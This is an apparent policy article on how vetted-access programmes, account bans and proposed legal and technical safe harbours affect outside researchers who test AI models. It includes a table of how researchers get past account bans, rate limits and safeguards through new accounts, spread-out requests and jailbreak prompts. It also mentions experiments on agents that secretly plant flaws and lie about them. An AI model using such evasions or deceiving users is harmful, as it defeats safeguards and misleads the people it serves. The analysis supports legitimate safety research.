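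People who work under a pseudonym have to reveal their legal name, at least to the company and Persona. Some people in the documented cases, such as log4j and Thebes, are known mainly by their account names. A tester who gives their legal name to the company whose model they are studying may reasonably worry that the company will connect them to tests the rules forbid.

OpenAI also requires individuals to have a physical security key, a small device that confirms the owner is present at login. This is sensible because someone who stole a vetted account would also get its looser safeguards. But joining creates a new way to lose the account, because OpenAI turns off password login and the usual email recovery. It warns that a member who loses every login method and recovery key may lose the account permanently.

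Passing an identity check doesn't protect anyone from a ban. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company may ban a verified account for the same reasons as any other account.

Location can also keep excellent researchers out of the programmes. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. According to an earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company considers an organisation's legal environment, including the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

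### What approval leaves in force

Members of both programmes must still follow the ordinary usage policies. Anthropic may "review, narrow, or withdraw" programme access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI makes members responsible for staying within their approved purpose.

Losing programme access is a milder penalty than a ban. OpenAI says a member who loses Trusted Access keeps their ChatGPT account and existing chats. But neither company promises to remove someone from the programme before closing their account, or to treat approval as a defence on appeal.

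OpenAI also applies its automated checks for suspected hacking to GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, even though it reserves those models for vetted customers.

Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. It also requires human review of automated safety flags by default. This could help a researcher whose requests look alarming, since a reviewer may notice that the work fits the approved purpose. But the company doesn't say whether reviewers see members' applications or treat flags on members' requests more leniently.

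Members still run into mistaken blocks. OpenAI says its safeguards may stop a request that is offensive or too ambiguous, and asks members to contact support if a clearly defensive request is blocked. In an email to a member in September, Anthropic (2026) pointed to a form for reporting false positives and said ransomware development would stay blocked whatever a customer's status.

Approval probably lowers a security researcher's risk, since members should trigger fewer blocks and have explained their work in advance. However, there are no published figures comparing bans of members and non-members. The log4j case doesn't show whether approval helps, because CafeF could not establish whether log4j had applied to either of OpenAI's schemes. The day after the ban, another user asked OpenAI whether people can analyse the software on their own devices with standard access or need Daybreak. CafeF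 found no public reply.

### The August 2026 lockout

On 19 August 2026, some vetted members of Daybreak Blue found that their access had disappeared. The forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* contains more than a dozen posts from affected users. One had passed verification on 11 August, and another had lost access a day after receiving it. Several said they had received no warning, and one reported an error even when trying to read old conversations in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

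OpenAI replied in the thread that a technical issue had affected "a limited set of users", without giving a number, and that they would need to verify themselves again. It said it had emailed them instructions and was making sure the problem didn't happen again. The users in the thread didn't say where they lived, so the thread doesn't show whether the problem was concentrated in particular countries.

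The instructions didn't work for everyone. Some users got an error before they could start. One reported being blocked from trying again after three failed attempts. Another, who said they had been approved for more than a month, reapplied on support's advice and was told they were ineligible. Support then said it couldn't restore the earlier approval or change the new result. Nobody in the thread reported getting their access back, though people whose second check succeeded had less reason to post again.

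OpenAI later apologised on its help page, writing that it had "corrected a technical issue in our verification process and removed access" from the affected accounts, and that this was its error. The wording suggests that OpenAI may have approved some people by mistake and removed them as part of the correction, in which case they may never have met the requirements. But OpenAI didn't say which requirement they had failed. It offered to review new applications under its current rules, without guaranteeing that anyone would regain access.

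The forum posts are self-reported, but OpenAI's statements confirm the main facts. Members lost access through the company's error and had to apply again. They lost a tier of access, not their whole accounts, so the incident is evidence that approved access is unreliable, not that OpenAI bans people it has vetted. For someone halfway through a study of how the looser model behaves, though, losing the tier would affect the experiment much as losing the account would.

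### Credits, biology and bounties

The companies also give away free use of their models, mostly for defending software. OpenAI has committed $10 million in API credits to cyber defence, and the first recipients include the security companies Socket and Semgrep. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and maintainers of open-source software to apply for subsidised access. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a $35 million Anthropic fund, paid in credits, for open-source developers and critical infrastructure security.

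These schemes help with the cost of access but do not address account suspensions. A nonprofit that tests AI models might qualify for OpenAI's subsidy, but it would have to explain how the credits would strengthen its cyber defences. A study of whether a model lies to its users would not strengthen them.

The life sciences programme that Anthropic's usage policy mentions may suit a biologist whose vaccine work triggers the filters. An AI researcher who asks 300 virology questions to measure what the model knows has a different purpose, and it is unclear whether Anthropic would accept that purpose.

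Bounties suit jailbreak research better because the company invites the attack, as when bug bounty hunters tested the filters on Claude Fable 5. An invitation satisfies Anthropic's requirement for prior authorisation, and a test OpenAI has requested doesn't count as "unsolicited". However, the company decides what to test, so a bounty for breaking the hacking filters wouldn't authorise a study of whether the model answers harmful questions more readily in Swahili.

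### Why looser filters don't help most safety research

A researcher measuring how well a model's safeguards resist attack needs the company to keep those safeguards in place, and not to close the account when they catch 15,000 attacks. If the company loosens the safeguards, the jailbreak success rate goes up and no longer applies to the product the public uses.

The security programmes don't give researchers permission to test the AI companies' own models. OpenAI's Daybreak covers systems that members "own, operate, or are explicitly authorized to test or analyze", and a researcher doesn't own OpenAI's model. Anthropic accepts bug bounty hunters as individual members, but its programme is for security work done with Claude, not for testing Claude itself. It also forbids "any request with stated malicious intent" in every tier, and many standard jailbreak prompts begin by stating such intent.

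Misalignment experiments fit these programmes even less well. Approval for defensive security work might cover asking Claude to write a deliberately flawed program for testing a detector, but it doesn't obviously cover telling an agent to plant the flaw secretly and lie about it.

Approved-access programmes best suit tests of hacking ability. Looser filters let a researcher see what the model can do, and an approved member can run authorised attacks on a practice network. But neither company lists measuring a model's dangerous abilities as a purpose of its programme, so an applicant would be relying on the company to interpret "security work" broadly.

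### Who gets in

Companies have a good reason to vet people before loosening safeguards against hacking. Criminals can pose as researchers in a prompt more easily than they can produce a registered company, certified staff and a record of published work. Vetting lets a company give defenders a model that completes nearly all advanced requests without giving it to everyone. Without vetting, companies might block defenders along with attackers.

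The evidence that applicants must provide favours people who are already established. AppSec Santa (2026), a trade newsletter, describes a researcher who was blocked by Anthropic's safeguards in the morning and approved by the company about three hours later. The newsletter concluded from early approvals that Anthropic was looking for public work tied to a specific organisation, such as published findings, conference talks or a security firm with customers. That is one writer's impression, but Anthropic now asks for similar evidence, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. To qualify for Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs, among other things, a business registration at least a year old and two testers with security certificates.

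These criteria can be checked, so they don't by themselves show favouritism, but they exclude a talented student who has published nothing. Defense Access reduces the problem by admitting individuals. Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks, but warns that high demand is delaying Red Team Access reviews.

Selective access lets AI companies help to decide which defenders can use the strongest tools, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes it as a new centre of power. OpenAI presents its programme as a way to avoid choosing favourites. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). But a company that approves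 some applicants and refuses others is still choosing who gets access, even if it approves thousands.

Safety researchers have an additional problem, because they may be studying the company that decides whether to admit them. A researcher who reports that Claude deceives people embarrasses Anthropic, unlike a security firm that publishes flaws it used Claude to find in its own software. Longpre and colleagues argued in 2024 that companies' researcher access programmes lacked independence from corporate interests, represented too few kinds of researcher and had too little funding. Current programmes accept individuals, which partly addresses the complaint about representation, but the company still sets the criteria and judges the applications. OpenAI doesn't let its support staff explain the checks behind a failed verification or override the result.

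The companies' argument for vetting is also much weaker for deception research. It makes sense to check people before giving them a better hacking tool, because a criminal could do harm with it, but researchers who test whether the ordinary public model lies gain no ability that other customers lack.

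## What would protection from suspension look like, and has any company adopted it?

A company could protect outside researchers by promising to keep their accounts open while they test its model in good faith, and to promptly restore any account it closes by mistake. No major AI company appears to have made that promise to researchers in general. Several have promised not to sue some researchers, but that doesn't restore a closed account. The closest commitment is in a voluntary European code, and it covers only evaluators the companies have accepted.

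The idea comes mainly from a proposal that Longpre and colleagues published in March 2024, together with the open letter supporting it. They ask companies to commit voluntarily to a legal safe harbour, which would protect researchers from lawsuits, and a technical safe harbour, which would protect them from suspension. Both would apply to good-faith research, which they define by adapting a US Justice Department policy on security testing. Testers must look for flaws in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to improve safety. The proposal covers research on any behaviour that a company's usage policy forbids, so studies of hate speech or jailbreaks would qualify as well as conventional security tests.

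### What each side would promise

Under the legal safe harbour, the company would promise not to threaten or sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its rules for reporting flaws. It would also make four narrower promises:

- It would make no claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act for bypassing technical protections.
- It would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, which allows companies to sue people who access a computer without permission.
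- It would waive any terms of service that forbid the research, but only for that research.
- If someone else sued the researcher, it would make known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

Under the technical safe harbour, the company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise the accounts of researchers who follow the same rules. It would also promise four things:

- It would not limit research because the results might hurt the company.
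- It would offer an access programme with independent, transparent and timely review of research proposals.
- It would offer a transparent appeal to anyone whose account it restricts for alleged misuse.
- It would reinstate researchers whom it had penalised for good-faith work.

The promise about suspensions is weaker than the promise about lawsuits, because a company could close an honest researcher's account by mistake and still keep the promise by restoring the account.

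In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the company has opened to testing, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They could not publish details at all if doing so would break the law. They would also have to avoid disrupting the service or invading anyone's privacy. A researcher who came across another user's data would have to stop, report it, and delete every copy.

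Longpre and colleagues care most about who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. If the company alone decides, it can withdraw the protection from anyone whose findings embarrass it. They want researchers to be able to justify their work to someone outside the company, such as a court in a legal dispute or an independent reviewer after a suspension.

### One researcher, two routes

Under the technical safe harbour, trusted institutions could approve researchers before they start, or researchers could get a fair review after a suspension.

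Wanjiru, a doctoral student in Nairobi, wants to know whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests less reliably in Swahili than in English. She plans to send 300 requests five times in each language, for a total of 3,000 messages. If the company's misuse classifier flags a third of them, her account will have 1,000 flags.

In a system of advance approval, Wanjiru takes her plan to her university, which the company already accepts as a partner. The university reviews the plan and gives her access through its own API key, the code that identifies a customer's software. When the company's systems flag her test, the company can see that the requests came from a university key. Longpre and colleagues don't say what the company should do next, but the obvious step is to ask the university, which can confirm that it approved the test.

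The university is responsible for any misuse of its keys, so it has a reason to check plans carefully. But as with other shared accounts, if another student used the university's access to write malware, the company might cut off the whole university, including Wanjiru. The university could reduce this risk by giving each researcher a separate key.

Longpre and colleagues cite a precedent in social media research, where the University of Michigan acted as an intermediary for independent access to Meta's user data. For AI, they suggest starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US government programme that shares computing resources with researchers and already works with AI developers. NAIRR would help choose the partners, including universities outside the United States and nonprofits such as EleutherAI. If Wanjiru's university were not a partner, she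 would need one elsewhere to sponsor her.

Under review afterwards, Wanjiru deals with the company directly. Longpre and colleagues sketch a version in which she registers her study first. Her form gives her name, API key, university, fellow investigators, research topic and timetable, and lists the forbidden subjects she will ask about. When the flags arrive, the company compares her account with the form and asks three questions:

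1. Does the account belong to a recognised academic or research institution?
2. Do the violations match the registered topics and dates?
3. Is there any evidence that she has broken the disclosure rules, for example by publishing a flaw before reporting it?

If the answers are in Wanjiru's favour, the company can exempt her account. If it still has concerns, it can suspend the account and explain why to her supervisor or university. Suppose in the third week she adds questions about nerve agents, which her form doesn't mention. The company suspends her, and she appeals, ideally to an independent reviewer. The reviewer may ask the head of her department whether the university stands by the work. Longpre and colleagues suggest 30 days as a fair time limit.

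She could therefore lose a month even if her appeal succeeded. If the company updated the model in the meantime, half of her 3,000 answers would come from the old version and half from the new one, and she would have to start again. A promise to restore accounts promptly protects her ability to do research better than it protects a particular study.

Registration gives the company useful evidence, but the form's first question would exclude many of the people in the documented cases. As far as the published accounts show, neither Tim Boucher nor Reid Southen, the artist who co-signed the proposal and whom Midjourney repeatedly suspended, belonged to a research institution when he ran his tests. If they hadn't registered, the company could suspend them and they could only appeal. Approval in advance might suit them better if a nonprofit agreed to sponsor people without a university affiliation.

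### Why a promise not to sue leaves the account closed

A legal safe harbour alone would not protect a researcher's account, because a company needs a court to win damages but can close an account itself in seconds. If Wanjiru had only that protection, the company could not sue her over the 3,000 messages, but it could still lock her out on the first afternoon. In a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Longpre and several co-authors make the same point about other technical measures, such as limits on how many requests an account can send.

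The waiver of the terms of service would help a suspended researcher a little. She could argue on appeal that she had broken no rule, because the company had waived its ban on jailbreaks for research like hers. But the company might have another ground for closing her account. OpenAI, for example, can end individual users' access over a risk of harm even if they have broken no rule.

The legal promise does little to protect a researcher's account, but it is still worth having. A student who loses an account can usually find another project, while a lawsuit from a large company could ruin her. The promise would also let researchers publish findings the company dislikes without fear of being sued over the testing.

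The legal safe harbour covers only civil claims by the company, so it can't protect a researcher from prosecution. Generating some images is a crime in some countries whatever the purpose, and Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments issue their own guidance or protections for tests that involve such images.

### What the copyright decision showed

The difference between the two kinds of protection mattered in the 2024 decision on section 1201, the US ban on bypassing technical locks. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions to the ban on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption that would let people bypass the controls on generative AI models to study bias. Supporters, including the Hacking Policy Council and the bug bounty company HackerOne, wanted it to cover other harmful outputs too.

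The supporters had to show that section 1201 was stopping them. In its recommendation, the U.S. Copyright Office agreed that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright, but found that section 1201 was unlikely to apply to any of the three barriers that researchers complained about.

| Barrier | How researchers get past it | Why section 1201 probably doesn't apply |
|---|---|---|
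| Accounts | Open a new one after a ban, or use one in breach of the terms | Logging in with a valid password doesn't bypass the login system, as most district courts have held |
| Rate limits | Slow the requests down, or spread them across internet addresses | The limits don't demand any information before granting access, and slowing down complies with them |
| Safeguards in the model or its filters | Jailbreak prompts | Countless ordinary prompts pass through, so the safeguards don't control access, and the system processes a jailbreak like any other prompt |

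The exemption therefore could not have prevented account closures. It would have removed one possible lawsuit but left the company's contract, monitoring and power to close accounts unchanged. The Office noted that the supporters themselves had cited Longpre and colleagues' statement that legal safe harbours don't prevent suspensions. Englund, who spoke for a coalition of copyright owners at the hearing, said the Office "can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations".

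The Office also examined the evidence of harm closely. The suspension risk in *Masterkey*, the jailbreak study that kept an experiment small, concerned Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu. The same team tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google and reported no trouble. Southen opened two more accounts after his first bans and finished his project, although Midjourney banned those accounts too. The Office concluded that section 1201 had caused neither the suspension risk nor Southen's bans. Its reading also makes *Masterkey* weaker evidence about American companies.

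The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, partly disagreed. It accepted that section 1201 didn't cover opening new accounts or getting around rate limits. But it thought the law could apply to using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden system prompt, and it supported an exemption. It said an exemption would still be useful where a contract banned the research, because breaking a contract may carry a lighter penalty than violating section 1201. This is a good argument for removing the legal risk, but the exemption would not have restored suspended accounts.

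The Register also warned that granting an unnecessary exemption might suggest that similar research without one was illegal. The Register added that an exemption for research on companies' servers without permission could raise the companies' costs, since running a model for thousands of test requests is expensive, and that this might make free or cheap services harder to offer.

The Librarian of Congress followed the Register of Copyrights' advice in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). The reasoning gave some comfort to researchers who feared section 1201, although a court could read the law differently. The Register suggested that Congress "may wish to act" on the problem of company control.

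### Impostors, costs and careless approvers

A safe harbour could attract criminals who pose as researchers. Under the proposal, protection depends on what people do, so anyone who steals data or breaks the disclosure rules loses the protection, even if they called themselves a researcher. Longpre and colleagues add that requiring a registered plan and a university's backing would probably exclude the vast majority of malicious users.

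This reply works better for lawsuits than for suspensions, because a company can sue a thief months later, when the facts are clear, but has to decide about an account while it is still active. One data thief whom Anthropic caught gained access to dozens of organisations' systems in under two days. No company could leave an account like that open during a 30-day review. Under the proposal, a company could still suspend anyone who hadn't registered, and even a registered researcher if it had concerns. In practice, researchers would get a better-informed first decision and a fair second one, but they could still be suspended.

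An institution's backing is also imperfect evidence. Anthropic couldn't establish what the banned bird-flu researcher intended, even though that person's institution seemed credible.

Reviewing researchers takes staff time, and Longpre and colleagues suspected in 2024 that companies had too few people to handle applications for access. They want universities and nonprofits to do much of the work in exchange for wider access. The workload may be modest. If 3,000 researchers registered in a year and each form took an hour to check, checking them would take fewer than two full-time workers. Anthropic already receives far more than 3,000 appeals every half-year. Each appeal from a suspended researcher would take longer to review than a form, and finding independent reviewers who understand both biology and jailbreaks might be harder than paying them.

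Delegating the work to universities also shifts the cost to them. A rich university could accept responsibility for misuse and hire someone to review plans. A small one might refuse, or approve only the safest studies, and its researchers would then find their own university as cautious as they had feared the company would be.

The approvers could also favour the companies. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would have "severe limitations" if companies chose very few partners or left out the critical ones, so they want NAIRR to help choose them. But AI developers donate computing credits through NAIRR, so it isn't wholly independent of them. Publishing the criteria and the outcomes would help more, because outsiders could then see if a company kept rejecting studies of deception while approving uncontroversial ones. Careless approval is easier to control, since an institution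 that approved a criminal would risk losing its access.

Another objection is that a dangerous answer, such as a synthesis route for a nerve agent, could leak from a researcher's laptop as easily as from anyone else's. Longpre and colleagues answer this mainly with the duty of confidentiality. Published jailbreak studies have also limited what they reveal. Those considered by the U.S. Copyright Office redacted harmful outputs, printed only a few examples or omitted them.

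The objection is weaker against a technical safe harbour, which protects the researcher's account without changing the filters. A company could keep refusing every one of Wanjiru's requests and still promise not to ban her for sending them. This suits jailbreak research, which needs the safeguards left in place. Attacks that succeed would still be dangerous, and a company could reasonably require advance approval for research on the most harmful subjects, such as pathogens.

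Longpre and colleagues also list protecting companies' secrets among the unsolved problems. Testing can expose a company's intellectual property or other sensitive data, and the more researchers a scheme admits, the harder it is to ensure that they all follow the disclosure rules. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the definition of good faith may have to change as AI creates new risks, and that their proposal needs a fuller debate with its critics and more evidence about its effects.

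Finally, companies may have to answer to regulators or courts if someone misuses an account they left open. The proposal doesn't change a company's duty to prevent misuse, nor does it protect research that is already illegal. A registration form might even help a company show a regulator why it had tolerated 1,000 flags. But Longpre and colleagues wrote with US law in mind, and they note that other countries may have quite different requirements.

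*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a badly drafted safe harbour for formal auditors could leave neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm. The paper therefore recommends narrow protections that people earn by following accepted practices, and it rejects blanket immunity. Under its proposal, someone could check whether a researcher had met the conditions if there was a dispute.

### What companies and lawmakers have adopted

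Most of what companies, governments and other bodies have adopted by late 2026 covers legal action, not suspension.

| Measure | Lawsuits | Suspension |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safe harbour, as widened in 2024 | Covers some academic research on model safety | No promise |
| Anthropic's and Meta's safe harbours, as of 2024 | Cover conventional security research, at the company's discretion | No promise |
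| Cohere's permission for stress testing, as of 2024 | No explicit promise | No explicit promise, but permitted tests don't break its rules |
| HackerOne's AI Research Safe Harbor, since 2026 | Covers good-faith AI research at organisations that adopt it | No promise in HackerOne's guide |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, since 2025 | Covers external evaluators whom the company has accepted | Apparently covers the same evaluators |
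| US copyright rules | No exemption, though the Copyright Office thinks section 1201 rarely applies | Outside the Office's power |

Companies have changed their own commitments little. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) found in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators, and that companies' policies often discouraged the evaluators' work. These researchers had themselves proposed such protection, but their finding is consistent with the companies' current rules, which still forbid most uninvited tests. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* still recommended introducing protection from both lawsuits and suspensions.

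HackerOne launched its safe harbour for AI research that same month. Until then, its standard statement had covered research on traditional systems such as websites and software. HackerOne says the new one extends to safety bypasses, unintended outputs and other AI-specific behaviour. The new statement addresses several complaints that Longpre and colleagues made in 2024. Under its terms, an organisation shouldn't decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and it can't withdraw the protection retroactively after a disagreement.

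Organisations have to opt in to the new statement, whereas HackerOne applies its older one to new programmes by default. Adopting the new statement also doesn't expand the list of systems that an organisation allows people to test. HackerOne's examples of top-tier programmes that offer safe harbour are the UK Ministry of Defence, General Motors, John Deere and the United States Postal Service, none of which is an AI developer.

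HackerOne also defines a safe harbour as a promise that researchers "will not be subject to legal action". Its guide does not discuss closed accounts, and HackerOne (2026) announced the measure as a way to provide authorisation and legal protection. Authorisation might help a researcher appeal a suspension, as a waiver of the terms would, but an organisation could adopt the statement without changing its automatic suspensions.

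The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further but covers a smaller group. Developers can voluntarily use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. For the most capable models, the code asks companies to give independent external evaluators free access and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for their tests or for publishing the results. Evaluators must meet conditions similar to those in the 2024 proposal, such as not misusing personal data and following the company's disclosure procedure.

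Closing an account is the most obvious example of technical retaliation, so this provision seems to combine both safe harbours. But companies choose the evaluators from those who apply, so Wanjiru would first have to be accepted, and a company could reject her without retaliating. Because the provision forbids punishment for testing, it also might not cover an automated ban that nobody intended as a punishment. No public case has tested the provision, so it is too early to judge how the companies apply it.

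US law protects researchers mainly from prosecution, and mainly in conventional security work. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would stop charging good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. CyberScoop describes that policy as one of the models for HackerOne's framework. The policy binds only prosecutors, so companies can still sue a researcher or close an account.

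*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) noted that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but not yet AI safety research. No federal or state law since then seems to stop a company from closing a safety researcher's account. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, protects employees who report serious dangers, but it gives outside testers no right to an account. Bills that would protect researchers' accounts are harder to rule out than laws in force, because many AI bills attract little notice and never reach a vote.

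Companies can protect researchers from suspension without a law requiring it. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that they publish on their websites which tests they permit, open a channel for reporting many kinds of harm, and promise not to retaliate against people who use it. A company could start with one subject, such as tests of whether its ordinary chatbot deceives users, which carry little risk of helping someone who is only posing as a researcher.
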